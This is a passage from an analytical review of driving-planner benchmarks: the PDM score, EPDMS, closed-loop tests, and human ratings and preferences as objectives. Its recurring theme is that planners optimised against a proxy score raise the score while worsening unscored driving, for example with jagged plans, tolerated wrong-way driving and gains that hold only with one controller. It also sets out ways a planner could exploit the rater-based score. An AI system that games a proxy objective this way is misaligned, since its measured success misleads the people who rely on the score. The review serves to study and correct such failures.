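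EPDMS also doesn't penalise a planner for an offence that the human driver committed in the same scene, such as crossing a line to get round an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes too.

The full test has a second round. For each recorded scene, the team rendered camera images in advance from about a dozen positions where the car might be four seconds later. The planner plans again from each position, and the results from positions closest to the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the scores from the two rounds.

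### Before and after training on the score

The score began to influence planner design almost immediately. In 2024, 143 teams entered the first NAVSIM competition. The winning planner generated many trajectories and chose among them partly by predicting their subscores. Other teams have since used the PDM score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues asked whether a higher benchmark score still means better driving after a planner has been trained to raise that score. For each planner, they compared published versions from before and after this training. Two of the planners, ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD, first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained with the PDM score as their reward.

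| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| EPDMS, first round only | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Heading jitter (radians, lower is better) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and simulated drive (m) | 0.575 | 0.893 | 0.743 | 0.745 |

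A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds outside a junction. After the training, ReCogDrive-2B failed this check in 20 per cent of scenes, up from 14 per cent.

Heading jitter measures how much a plan zigzags. A plan consists of eight points half a second apart, and θᵢ is the direction of the line leading to point i:

jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

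A straight line or a steady bend has a jitter of 0. After training, ReCogDrive-2B's average jitter was about 1.7, which is the jitter of a plan that swings back and forth by 8° every half second. Its average before training corresponds to swings of about 2.4°.

NoRD improved on nearly every measure, so training on the score does not have to make the unscored parts of driving worse. It started from a much lower score and had more obvious mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of human driving trajectories, which may have kept it from producing odd plans, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

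A change in driving can fail to affect the score if the formula leaves it out, a threshold hides it, or the controller removes it before scoring begins.

### Driving on the wrong side for free

NAVSIM's software checks whether the car drives against the traffic, but this check has a weight of zero in the original PDM score. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect with 42 pairs of plans from 37 scenes. In each pair, one plan follows the route, while the other has the same speeds but runs further to one side, so the car travels against the traffic for an average of 8.8 m. Both plans pass the gates, make almost the same progress and get the same marks for time-to-collision and comfort.

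The scores differed by an average of 0.00002. If correct direction had been a gate, the wrong-way plans would have scored about 0.80 lower.

This shows that the score permits wrong-way driving, but training on the score need not lead to it. Both sizes of ReCogDrive drove in the wrong direction slightly more often after training, while NoRD did so less often. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes missing from the score get worse because they compete with the scored ones, but driving on the correct side often doesn't compete with them. A planner that learns to stay on the road may well also improve its lane position.

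The conflict is clearer when a planner searches hard for a high score. After one round of search with TOAD, the method of Xu and colleagues, the real PDM score of the trajectory with the highest predicted score had risen by 0.008, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's safeguards, which include a penalty for moving far from the planner's own choice, reduced this loss. In a later version of TOAD whose objective included direction, the direction score rose very slightly during the search. The two versions differed in other ways, but the result suggests that adding a missing attribute to the objective can prevent the loss.

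### Comfort limits that hardly any drive breaks

Zhu and colleagues found that only 410 of 291,504 simulated drives (0.14 per cent) failed the comfort check. One reason is that the limits are generous. The car may accelerate at up to 2.40 m/s², brake at up to 4.05 m/s² and have a jerk of up to 4.13 m/s³ along the road. The acceleration limit is above the level that de Winkel's typical participant found terrible, and the jerk limit is about twice the level that Xue's riders found unacceptable. The limit on sideways acceleration has no effect, because the recorded value is always zero.

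Dauner and colleagues had already noticed the near-perfect comfort scores and concluded that planners learn smooth driving by imitating people. That may be partly true. On a set of difficult scenes, the human drivers and two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive came, on average, only about a third of the way to the nearest comfort limit. But all of them could have driven twice as harshly and usually still received a full comfort score, so the comfort term does almost nothing to keep a planner's driving gentle during training.

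Thresholds also produce ties. The second version of DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate trajectories per scene. In 274 of the 450 difficult scenes, multiple candidates tied for the highest PDM score, about 147 on average. Heading jitter among the tied candidates ranged from 0.43 to 7.29, but the score did not favor the smoothest.

nuPlan shows the effect of a pass-or-fail limit over longer drives. It is the collection of recorded drives from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, together with a closed-loop simulator. Planners in nuPlan receive the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. They drive for 15 seconds and replan ten times a second. The PDM score is a simplified version of nuPlan's own closed-loop score, which also has gates and a pass-or-fail comfort term.

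Zhu and colleagues compared a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning with a reward based on nuPlan's score. The planner's score rose from 0.855 to 0.889 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when the traffic reacted to the car. Average peak jerk along the road also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ with replayed traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ with reactive traffic. The car still passed the comfort check in about 99 per cent of drives.

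Most passengers would probably accept this exchange. With replayed traffic, the share of drives in which the car left the road fell from 5.8 to 1.6 per cent. The jerk is slightly above the level that Xue's riders found annoying, but they felt it repeatedly, and these figures are single peaks. However, the comfort term would have been the same if the peaks had doubled, so a designer who looked only at the score could not tell when the exchange had stopped being worthwhile.

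### Jagged plans and a smoothing controller

NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, and the controller smooths the plan before the car follows it. Another planner in the study, Qwen-Drive, was trained with a reward similar to the PDM score. After training, its plans had an average peak acceleration of 1.65 m/s² and peak braking of 1.88 m/s², but the simulated car reached only 0.28 and 0.53 m/s².

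To measure how much a plan's shape affects the score, Zhu and colleagues edited finished plans and scored them again. They smoothed the visibly wavy plans from the second version of DiffusionDrive by moving each inner point to the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70 to 74 per cent of the heading jitter and changed the average PDM score by less than 0.01. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans without changing the paths, which cut the largest jump in planned speed by almost half and changed the score by 0.0002. In one scene, a wavy plan scored 0.979, above the human driver's 0.878.

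Passengers feel only the car's motion, so a wavy plan may not matter if the car drives smoothly. Heading jitter is therefore itself a proxy, and nobody asked people to ride in these cars or judge the drives. The simulated motion did become somewhat harsher. ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² after training, close to the upper limit of what de Winkel's typical participant called so-so. The peak in its plans rose much more, from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The stronger reason to worry about the plans is that another car may have a different controller, which might not smooth them as much.

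### The same training with and without the controller

Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the planners in closed loop with two ways of carrying out a plan. In one, NAVSIM's controller steered the simulated car. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to its planned position half a second ahead. In both cases the planner then replanned from the car's new position, eight times in four seconds. The tests used 288 difficult scenes in which an earlier planner had failed, and the other traffic moved as it had in the recordings.

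| Planner | Controller: before | Controller: after | Playback: before | Playback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |

(The figures are PDM scores before and after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, without and with search.)

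For three of the five planners, the optimisation clearly improved results with the controller but clearly worsened them in playback. With the controller, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 before training to 27 after. In playback, it rose from 26 to 111.

The planners may have learned to exaggerate, but that can't fully explain the damage to their scores in playback. If a controller damps every command, a planner that commands more motion than it needs gets about the right amount, just as a driver with a soft brake pedal learns to press harder. In playback, the car carries out the exaggerated command in full. But when Zhu and colleagues had the car follow Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching to playback changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005. Most of the damage arises when the planner keeps replacing its plans.

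In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the plans from Qwen-Drive's trained planner had the car slowing down in their second half-second. But by then the next plan had taken over, and it set a speed that was on average 2.2 m/s higher than the previous plan had set for that moment. Every new plan raised the speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene before the training. In one scene, the car approached a junction at 18 km/h and left the road four seconds later at 62 km/h, although the plans had kept including braking. With the controller, new plans raised the speed by only 0.6 m/s on average.

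Real cars have controllers too, so the controller results are probably closer to how these planners would drive on a road. Zhu and colleagues say that a planner and controller working well together is not a failure of the benchmark. But the reversal shows that the gain depends on the combination. An engineer who moved the trained planner to a car whose controller follows plans more closely could lose the whole gain and more, and could not have foreseen this from the original score. How often this would happen is unknown, because playback is an extreme case and the test used only short, hard scenes with traffic that did not react.

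### How well the score predicts closed-loop driving

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, tested whether planners with high open-loop scores also drive well in closed loop. They collected published results for eight planners that had both a PDM score and a result on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The older measure, distance from the human driver's path, had no reliable relation to closed-loop results among seven planners.

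The largest difference in ranking was for SafeDrive, a planner that came third on the PDM score and fifth on Bench2Drive. It scored best for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Their own figures give this little support, since SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than two of the planners that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive (82.3 and 81.8). Only eight planners were compared, and results can vary by about 5 points from run to run, so some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance.

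Cao and colleagues used a larger sample, 83 planners. A single-round score explained about 70 per cent of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, and the two-round version explained about 80 per cent. They do not claim that either score predicts performance in real cars.

These correlations are consistent with the reversals, because a score can separate good planners from bad ones and still be a poor measure of how training on it changed one planner. Cao's sample ranged from planners that simply held the car's speed to the best rule-based planner, and most were never optimised for the PDM score.

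The score is much less informative among the leading planners. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published planners and one of their own on 269 junction turns in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. Four of the published planners scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on EPDMS, close to the human driver's 94.5. On the turns in NAVSIM, 86 to 95 per cent of their plans succeeded. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four planners completed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the planner and simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

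The cars usually failed by leaving the road or not taking the turn, and only about one failure in ten was a collision with another vehicle. Small heading errors inside the junction were often enough to cause a failure. When Gao and colleagues corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°, about half of the failed turns they tested succeeded. The original NAVSIM test cannot detect this weakness, because every plan starts from a position that a human driver reached. Even in the second round of the newer version, no plan starts from a position that the planner reached through its own mistakes.

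*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially large mismatch between PDM scores and simulator results. The planner DrivoR had the highest PDM score in the comparison, 93.7, but scored only 0.349 out of 1 in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. Another planner, with a PDM score of 88.6, scored 0.774. It had an advantage because it had trained in AlpaSim, but it also did more than twice as well as DrivoR in a simulator where neither had trained.

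There is also evidence that training on these scores can help closed-loop driving. In *DriveReward* (2026), a planner trained with a PDM score predicted by a neural network improved from 40.2 to 51.4 on Bench2Drive. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car. The original planner completed one of five trials without the safety driver having to brake, and a version with further open-loop training completed four of five, mainly because it slowed down earlier. The difference could be luck with so few trials, but this is the only one of these results from a real car.

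Closed-loop scores are also proxies. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve nuPlan's most widely used test set. The simulated traffic there is also predictable and cooperative. The rule-based planner behind the PDM score gets about 93 out of 100 on that set. On 1,000 scenes they chose for their difficult interactions, it got 24 with the same kind of traffic. Their formula is stricter, giving 0 unless the car reaches its goal, and this planner cannot change lanes. But a planner with that limitation should not score near 100 on a general test of driving.

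### What the repairs achieve

The most direct fix is to score more of the qualities that matter in driving. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019. In the full two-round test, with new plans for every scene, both sizes of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive scored the same as their earlier versions, within the margin of error, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.079. The trained planners stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their successive plans were no longer consistent with each other. ReCogDrive-2B's pass rate for extended comfort fell from 76 to 33 per cent in the first round.

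EPDMS is thus better at detecting the side effects of training on the PDM score. It is less clear whether it would work well as a training target. It still depends heavily on thresholds, and DiffusionDrive's candidates tied for first place in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes. A planner can also score very well without passing every check. In March 2026, a rule-based planner had the highest score in Cao's published comparison despite failing extended comfort in about two-thirds of scenes. Failing that check lowers a plan's score by at most 2/16, and a planner can recover part of that loss through progress.

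Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the pass-or-fail comfort mark with three different continuous formulas on the two versions of DiffusionDrive. The newer, wavier version stayed ahead under each formula, keeping between 65 and 98 per cent of its original lead. The new formulas still measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it. A continuous mark might have more effect during training, when it would reward every small improvement, but the study only rescored finished plans.

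Publishing the parts of the score separately takes little effort, and both Zhu and Wang recommend it. NoRD shows why it helps. Its progress mark rose by 0.091 after training, although the car was driving slightly slower. The mark rose because the score counts progress as zero whenever a plan fails a gate, and the share of plans that passed both gates had risen from 82 to 92 per cent. Among those that passed, progress had hardly changed. The separate marks can also show when a measure has stopped being useful. All eight planners in Wang's comparison had comfort marks of at least 99.9 per cent, so comfort did not affect their ranking.

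Zhu and colleagues also advise testing again after optimisation, in closed loop and with a different way of carrying out the plans. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes closed-loop evaluation as the best match for this kind of training, because the planner's actions affect the situations it meets next.

A planner can also train on those situations. In the study of turns, Gao and colleagues adapted an open-source lane-keeping system that completed 19 per cent of the turns in AlpaSim. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 per cent. They then let the system drive in the simulator and taught it to correct its path from the positions it reached, which raised the figure to 76 per cent. Over the two stages, its completion rate also rose in the two simulators where it had not trained, from 11 to 56 per cent in one and from 3 to 47 per cent in the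 other.

They next tried to fix the remaining failures by training the system on examples of a car returning to its line after someone had pushed it off. In tests with the same kind of push, the system recovered in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for a version that trained equally long without the new examples. On the turns it drove by itself, it did no better than that version in any of the three simulators.

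## Human ratings and demonstrations in place of a formula

Engineers wrote all the objectives described so far, and each one left out or mismeasured something people care about. Some researchers instead try to get the objective from people by recording how they drive, asking them to score possible trajectories, or asking which of two trajectories is better.

### Learning the weights from recorded driving

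Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the driving that scores best. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded driving and looks for weights under which that driving scores best. For a cost function J = Σ wᵢcᵢ, this means finding weights such that, in every recorded scene,

J(recorded trajectory) ≤ J(any other trajectory the driver could have chosen)

Taken literally, this doesn't work. If all the weights are zero, every trajectory costs the same, so the condition holds but the result is useless. Real drivers are also inconsistent, so there may be no other solution. A common version therefore assumes that drivers usually choose a low-cost trajectory but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability that they choose trajectory τ is

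P(τ) = exp(−J(τ)) / Σ exp(−J(τ′))

where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ available in the scene. A program then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With those weights, each attribute in the formula, such as speed or headway, has the same average in the predicted driving as in the recorded driving.

The designer no longer has to guess the weights but still has to list the attributes, and the method does nothing to match human driving on an attribute missing from the list. In the earlier example of the cyclist on a narrow road, suppose a driver waits 8 seconds to avoid passing at 0.8 m, which implies that w, the weight on passing too close, is above 11.4. The same driver passes at 0.8 m when the wait would be 20 seconds, so w must be below 28.6. Then the driver waits a minute behind a child on a bicycle, which would require w to be above 85.7.

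No single weight fits all three choices. The most probable weight under the formula is about 57, and it gets two of the choices wrong. A car using it would wait 20 seconds behind the adult cyclist and pass close to the child. The driver's choices were sensible, but the formula has no attribute for the cyclist's age.

A planner can also copy recorded human driving, with no cost function. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, describe two problems with this. Small errors add up until the car reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, and the planner is unlikely to drive better than the people it copies. In their own method, an expert watches the car practise in a simulator and takes over when it gets into danger, and the system learns from these takeovers without a hand-written reward. They also added a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind, to discourage sudden braking.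 An expert who takes over to prevent accidents gives the system little information about the drivers behind who merely have to slow down.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Copying a passenger's driving makes sense only if the passenger wants to be driven that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Each student first drove a 15 km simulated route with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through four stretches of the route in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

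The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the driving styles was their own. They changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy driving. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers calculated how defensive each style was from measures such as headway, braking distance before a junction and speed in turns.

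On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one stretch. Yet in each stretch, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they considered closest to their own driving, while 46 to 67 per cent misidentified their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. After watching their own lane change, one student remarked that the car had left more room than they would have.

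The difference between preferred and actual style also depended on the situation. It was significant in only two of the four stretches: a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at traffic lights. In an easier lane change, the students chose, on average, a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

This is fairly weak evidence. The statistical test treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people. The simulator did not move, which may have made speeds feel lower. The students also chose among only four styles, so their choices show which of those they liked best, not which style they would want if they could have any.

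If the result holds more generally, inverse reinforcement learning applied to a passenger's own driving would learn the wrong weights even with a complete list of attributes. Asking passengers to describe their driving style would not help much, since many can't recognise it. Basu and colleagues concluded that a car needs other kinds of input from its users, because people may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven.

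### Waymo's ratings of rare scenes

Ratings avoid this problem, because people can recognise good driving even if they would not have driven that way themselves. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of such ratings from the robotaxi company Waymo. It is based on 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving, such as a flock of birds on the road, a falling scooter or a cyclist losing control.

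For each scene, a trained rater picks the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater selects three that represent different decisions. At least one of the three has to be good. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The rater may take off more when several faults occur together.

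This scoring guide is itself a small cost function, with weights of 2 and 1, and the rater decides which penalties apply. A trajectory with only a safety fault scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. The braking penalty is the only one that covers comfort, and none covers courtesy.

Planners produce trajectories that no rater has seen, so Waymo compares each plan with the three rated trajectories to get a Rater Feedback Score (RFS). The comparison uses two moments, 3 and 5 seconds into the plan. A plan gets the full rating of a trajectory if it is close enough to it:

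| Time into the plan | Allowed distance to the side | Allowed distance ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply when the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more. They shrink steadily at lower speeds and are half as large below 1.4 m/s. Outside the limits, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the trajectory's rating, and d is the plan's distance from the trajectory divided by the allowed distance, in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. Only the highest of the plan's three scores counts. The RFS is the average over the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

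Suppose a plan matches a trajectory rated 10 after 3 seconds but is 2.7 m to the side of it after 5 seconds, and the other two rated trajectories are far away. At 5 seconds d is 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The RFS is the average of 10 and 3.2, which is 6.6.

### Waymo's case for ratings, and the gaps in the score

Xu and colleagues at Waymo argue that the usual measures fail in rare scenes. Scoring a plan by its distance from the recorded drive treats that drive as the only right answer, although a driver could often either brake or steer round an obstacle. The PDM score requires the exact position and future path of every obstacle, which is impractical for a flock of birds. It also gives 0 to any plan that leaves the road, although a driver may reasonably put two wheels on the verge to avoid a collision. It rewards comfort even in an emergency, when passengers would accept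 hard braking.

The RFS handles these cases better as long as one of the three rated trajectories contains the right response. If none does, a good plan may get the minimum score of 4. A plan that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left also gets a 4, as does one that exactly follows a trajectory rated 1.

The limits are also wide compared with the margins people care about. If the best trajectory passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.5 m after 3 seconds, a plan that passes at 0.5 m can still be within the limit and get the same score. The RFS is therefore a better measure of whether a planner made the right decision than of how considerately it carried out that decision.

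Across 19 entries on Waymo's public leaderboard, planners that stayed closer to the recorded drive tended to have a somewhat higher RFS, but there were clear exceptions. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances from the recording, 2.8 m, but also one of the lowest RFSs. HMVLM was further from the recording than many others, yet its RFS of 7.74 was near the top.

This shows that the two measures differ, but not which is closer to human judgement. Waymo also checked that the RFS rose when its own planner got improvements that ought to help, such as more cameras, and it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 over three such changes. Neither check had people rate the planners' own plans, which would have been the most direct test.

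Some teams already train on the RFS. A planner called Poutine used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA used distance from the recorded drive and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reward matching the final measure works better. But the two planners also had different training data, and a planner trained on a score should do well on that score whether or not its driving improves.

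*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways a planner could exploit the RFS in training. The score covers only two moments, so the plan can stray between them, and only the best match counts, so the planner can learn to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. The paper therefore trains with a different reward that checks the plan every second and takes a weighted average over the three rated trajectories, giving more weight to higher ratings.

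The weighted average can give a low score to a plan that follows a highly rated trajectory. Suppose two very different trajectories are rated 10 and 9, and their weights are in the ratio e¹⁰ to e⁹, or 73 to 27 per cent. A plan that follows the one rated 9 would get only about 2.4 points, whereas the RFS would give it 9. This removes much of the advantage of having several rated trajectories, which was to let a planner choose any good response.

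### Choosing between two trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to give each a score. A comparison also avoids the problem of units, since the rater doesn't have to convert seconds into metres. To turn comparisons into an objective, researchers often assume that every trajectory has a hidden score R and that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

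P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent, and if A is 2 points ahead, it is 88 per cent. A network learns to assign scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This method, called learning from preferences, needs no list of attributes. Like inverse reinforcement learning, though, it can only learn about differences that appear in the data.

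In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to choose the better of two trajectories without giving a score. To test it where rule-based scores fail, they looked for NAVSIM scenes in which human drivers had lost marks under EPDMS, the extended version of the PDM score. Most of the lost marks were for lane keeping or progress.

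Each of the 5,730 pairs contains the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed list. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes clearly more progress. EPDMS's weights favour the trajectory that stays in lane unless the other makes at least 40 percentage points more progress. In the remaining 2,441 pairs, the human made less progress and the two trajectories were otherwise faultless, so EPDMS always favours the one from the list.

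The paper's main author alone labelled all 1,166 test pairs, discarding any that seemed too ambiguous. The author judged the human driver's trajectory better in 92 per cent of the lane-keeping pairs and 60 per cent of the progress pairs. For the lane-keeping training pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human's trajectory was better. For the progress training pairs, they used labels from GPT-5. When given instructions based on the author's guidelines, GPT-5 had agreed with the author on 82 per cent of the progress test pairs.

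EPDMS agreed with the author on 41.4 per cent of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had picked scenes where they expected EPDMS to fail, so this figure does not estimate how often it is wrong in ordinary driving. GPT-5, given only a general prompt, agreed on 55.2 per cent. DriveCritic agreed on 76.0 per cent, but it changed its answer on 18 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

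The author preferred the human's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing it would have scored 78.2 per cent, slightly better than DriveCritic. DriveCritic had no information about which trajectory was the human's. But in more than half of its training pairs the label was just the human's trajectory, so it may partly have learned to recognise human driving instead of judging which trajectory suited the scene.

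### Deciding which rules apply

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, combine a vision-language model with the existing rules. Their model looks at the scene and decides which of seven EPDMS rules are relevant. The usual software then checks the trajectory against those rules only. Leaving out the gates for serious faults, the score is

S = Σ gᵢwᵢsᵢ / Σ gᵢwᵢ

where s is the mark for a rule, w is its weight and g is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. If a driver briefly moves out of lane to pass a stopped lorry and gets full marks for everything else, EPDMS gives 14/16, or 0.88. If the model switches off the lane-keeping rule, the score is 1.

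For training, people watched clips of human driving that had scored low on the rules and judged whether the driving was reasonable. They labelled 33,577 two-second clips, about 15 per cent of them as unreasonable. If people approved of a clip that had scored low on a rule, Sun and colleagues treated that rule as irrelevant in that scene.

The published examples show why fixed thresholds work poorly. The annotators accepted a driver who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped lorry, but rejected one who stayed in the opposite lane too long and one who cut through it on a left turn. They accepted drifting to the right within a lane to keep away from a barrier, but rejected creeping too close to pedestrians while turning right. A driver can break the same rule for a good or bad reason, and that reason is often visible in the camera image.

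Sun and colleagues used 1,083 test clips to measure how often each method scored a reasonable clip higher than an unreasonable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. EPDMS scored 58 per cent, the larger version of DriveJudge 79 per cent, and GPT-5.4, asked for a score directly, 49 per cent. When GPT-5.4's answers were converted to yes or no, 77 per cent were correct, the same as if it had answered "reasonable" every time.

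DriveJudge can ignore a rule that doesn't fit the scene but can't add a missing one, so the human labels improve how it uses the designers' list of attributes but don't extend the list. For example, one of the published clips shows a driver running a red light, and none of the seven rules covers traffic lights. Even when Sun and colleagues used the human verdicts themselves to switch the rules on and off, the resulting scores matched only 93.8 per cent of those verdicts.

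Switching rules off also made little difference to how planners rank. When Sun and colleagues rescored eight planners on NAVSIM, all of them scored higher than under EPDMS, but only the third and fourth swapped places, with scores of 0.911 and 0.912.

### The pairs that counted as ambiguous

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on DriveCritic's pairs, after removing 304 of the 1,166 test pairs by hand as ambiguous. In a typical removed pair, one trajectory creeps forward while the other stays still, and both are safe. But Song and colleagues had already discarded ambiguous pairs and considered the remaining preferences clear. Two researchers worked on both papers. The papers also differ on where the labels came from, since Sun and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4, with people checking its answers.

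| Method | Agreement on all 1,166 pairs | Agreement on the remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Always choosing the human's trajectory | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | not tested | 82.8% |

(The 70.5 per cent is the published result for distance from the human's path, which always favours the human's own trajectory.)

Sun and colleagues' filter seems to have removed every case in which DriveCritic's author had preferred a human who drove more slowly than the rules favour. Always choosing the human's trajectory was right for 912 pairs before the filtering and 608 afterwards. The difference, 304, is the number of pairs removed, so the author must have preferred the human's trajectory in all of them. The original test set had exactly 304 progress pairs with that preference.

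If so, the faster trajectory is the right answer in all the remaining progress pairs, and the test can't show whether a judge recognises justified caution. The filter also raised EPDMS's result by 15 percentage points without any change to its formula. A passenger or a pedestrian waiting to cross may care a great deal whether the car creeps forward or stays still, though Sun and colleagues may be right that many of these preferences were a matter of taste.

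### One driver's style and another's

If people disagree about good driving, a car could learn a separate objective for each person. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator and fill in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits. A network learned to match each questionnaire to that person's driving. The planner used the network's output to adjust its speed and steering, and it earned reward for driving as the person had.

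The simulated drives differed considerably between people. The planner averaged 32 km/h and kept about 40 m behind the car in front when using one driver's profile, but averaged 20 km/h and kept about 50 m behind when using another's. Wang and colleagues sorted the drivers into groups by style and checked whether the planner's drives fell into the right group. For the four drivers they reported, the drives did so on 83 to 92 per cent of test routes, compared with 25 to 58 per cent for an earlier method. Ten evaluators rated the similarity between the planner's driving and the person's own at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

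These results show that a planner can imitate individual styles, even those of two drivers it had not trained on, but not that the drivers would enjoy the ride. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the planner's driving resembled each person's own, which is a proxy for what the passenger wants. In Basu's experiment, people preferred a more defensive style than their own, so the passenger whose profile produced 32 km/h might prefer something slower.

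Passengers can also give the planner an instruction, such as saying that they are in a hurry. The reward then has the form

R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

A language model such as GPT-5 proposes weights and thresholds for each kind of instruction, and experts review them. On a set of simulated routes, the average travel time was 27 seconds with aggressive instructions and 47 seconds with conservative ones, but the share of successful drives was also lower with aggressive instructions, at 67.4 per cent compared with 71.6 per cent.

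An aggressive instruction also lowers the time-to-collision that the planner treats as safe. The passenger arrives sooner, but the people around the car bear some of the extra risk, and the planner has no profile or instructions from them. Personalised weights make more sense for attributes that affect only the passenger, such as how hard the car accelerates on an empty road.

### What raters don't see or feel

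Most of these judgements cover only a few seconds of driving. Waymo's raters score five-second trajectories, DriveCritic's pairs last four seconds and DriveJudge's clips last two. A few seconds is long enough to judge a swerve, but not to tell whether a car repeatedly hesitates at junctions or slowly makes its passengers sick.

Waymo's raters can also watch what the other road users did next. A trajectory that passes close to a pedestrian may look fine to them because the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, although the driver could not have known the pedestrian would. The recorded road users don't react to the new trajectory, so a rater has to imagine whether the driver behind would have had to brake.

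None of the raters in Song and colleagues' study felt the car move, and the researchers left one of the comfort scores out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and hard to judge by eye. This was sensible for a study based on images, but an objective learned only from such ratings would contain very little about comfort. A designer would have to add a comfort term by hand, and face the difficulties of choosing a limit on jerk, or collect ratings from people in moving cars.

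The raters are also a narrow group. Waymo used trained specialists, and one researcher labelled DriveCritic's whole test set. DriveCritic does not measure whether other raters would have agreed, and it acknowledges that its labels may be biased. No one asked cyclists or pedestrians how the same scenes would have felt to them.

### Optimising against a learned judge

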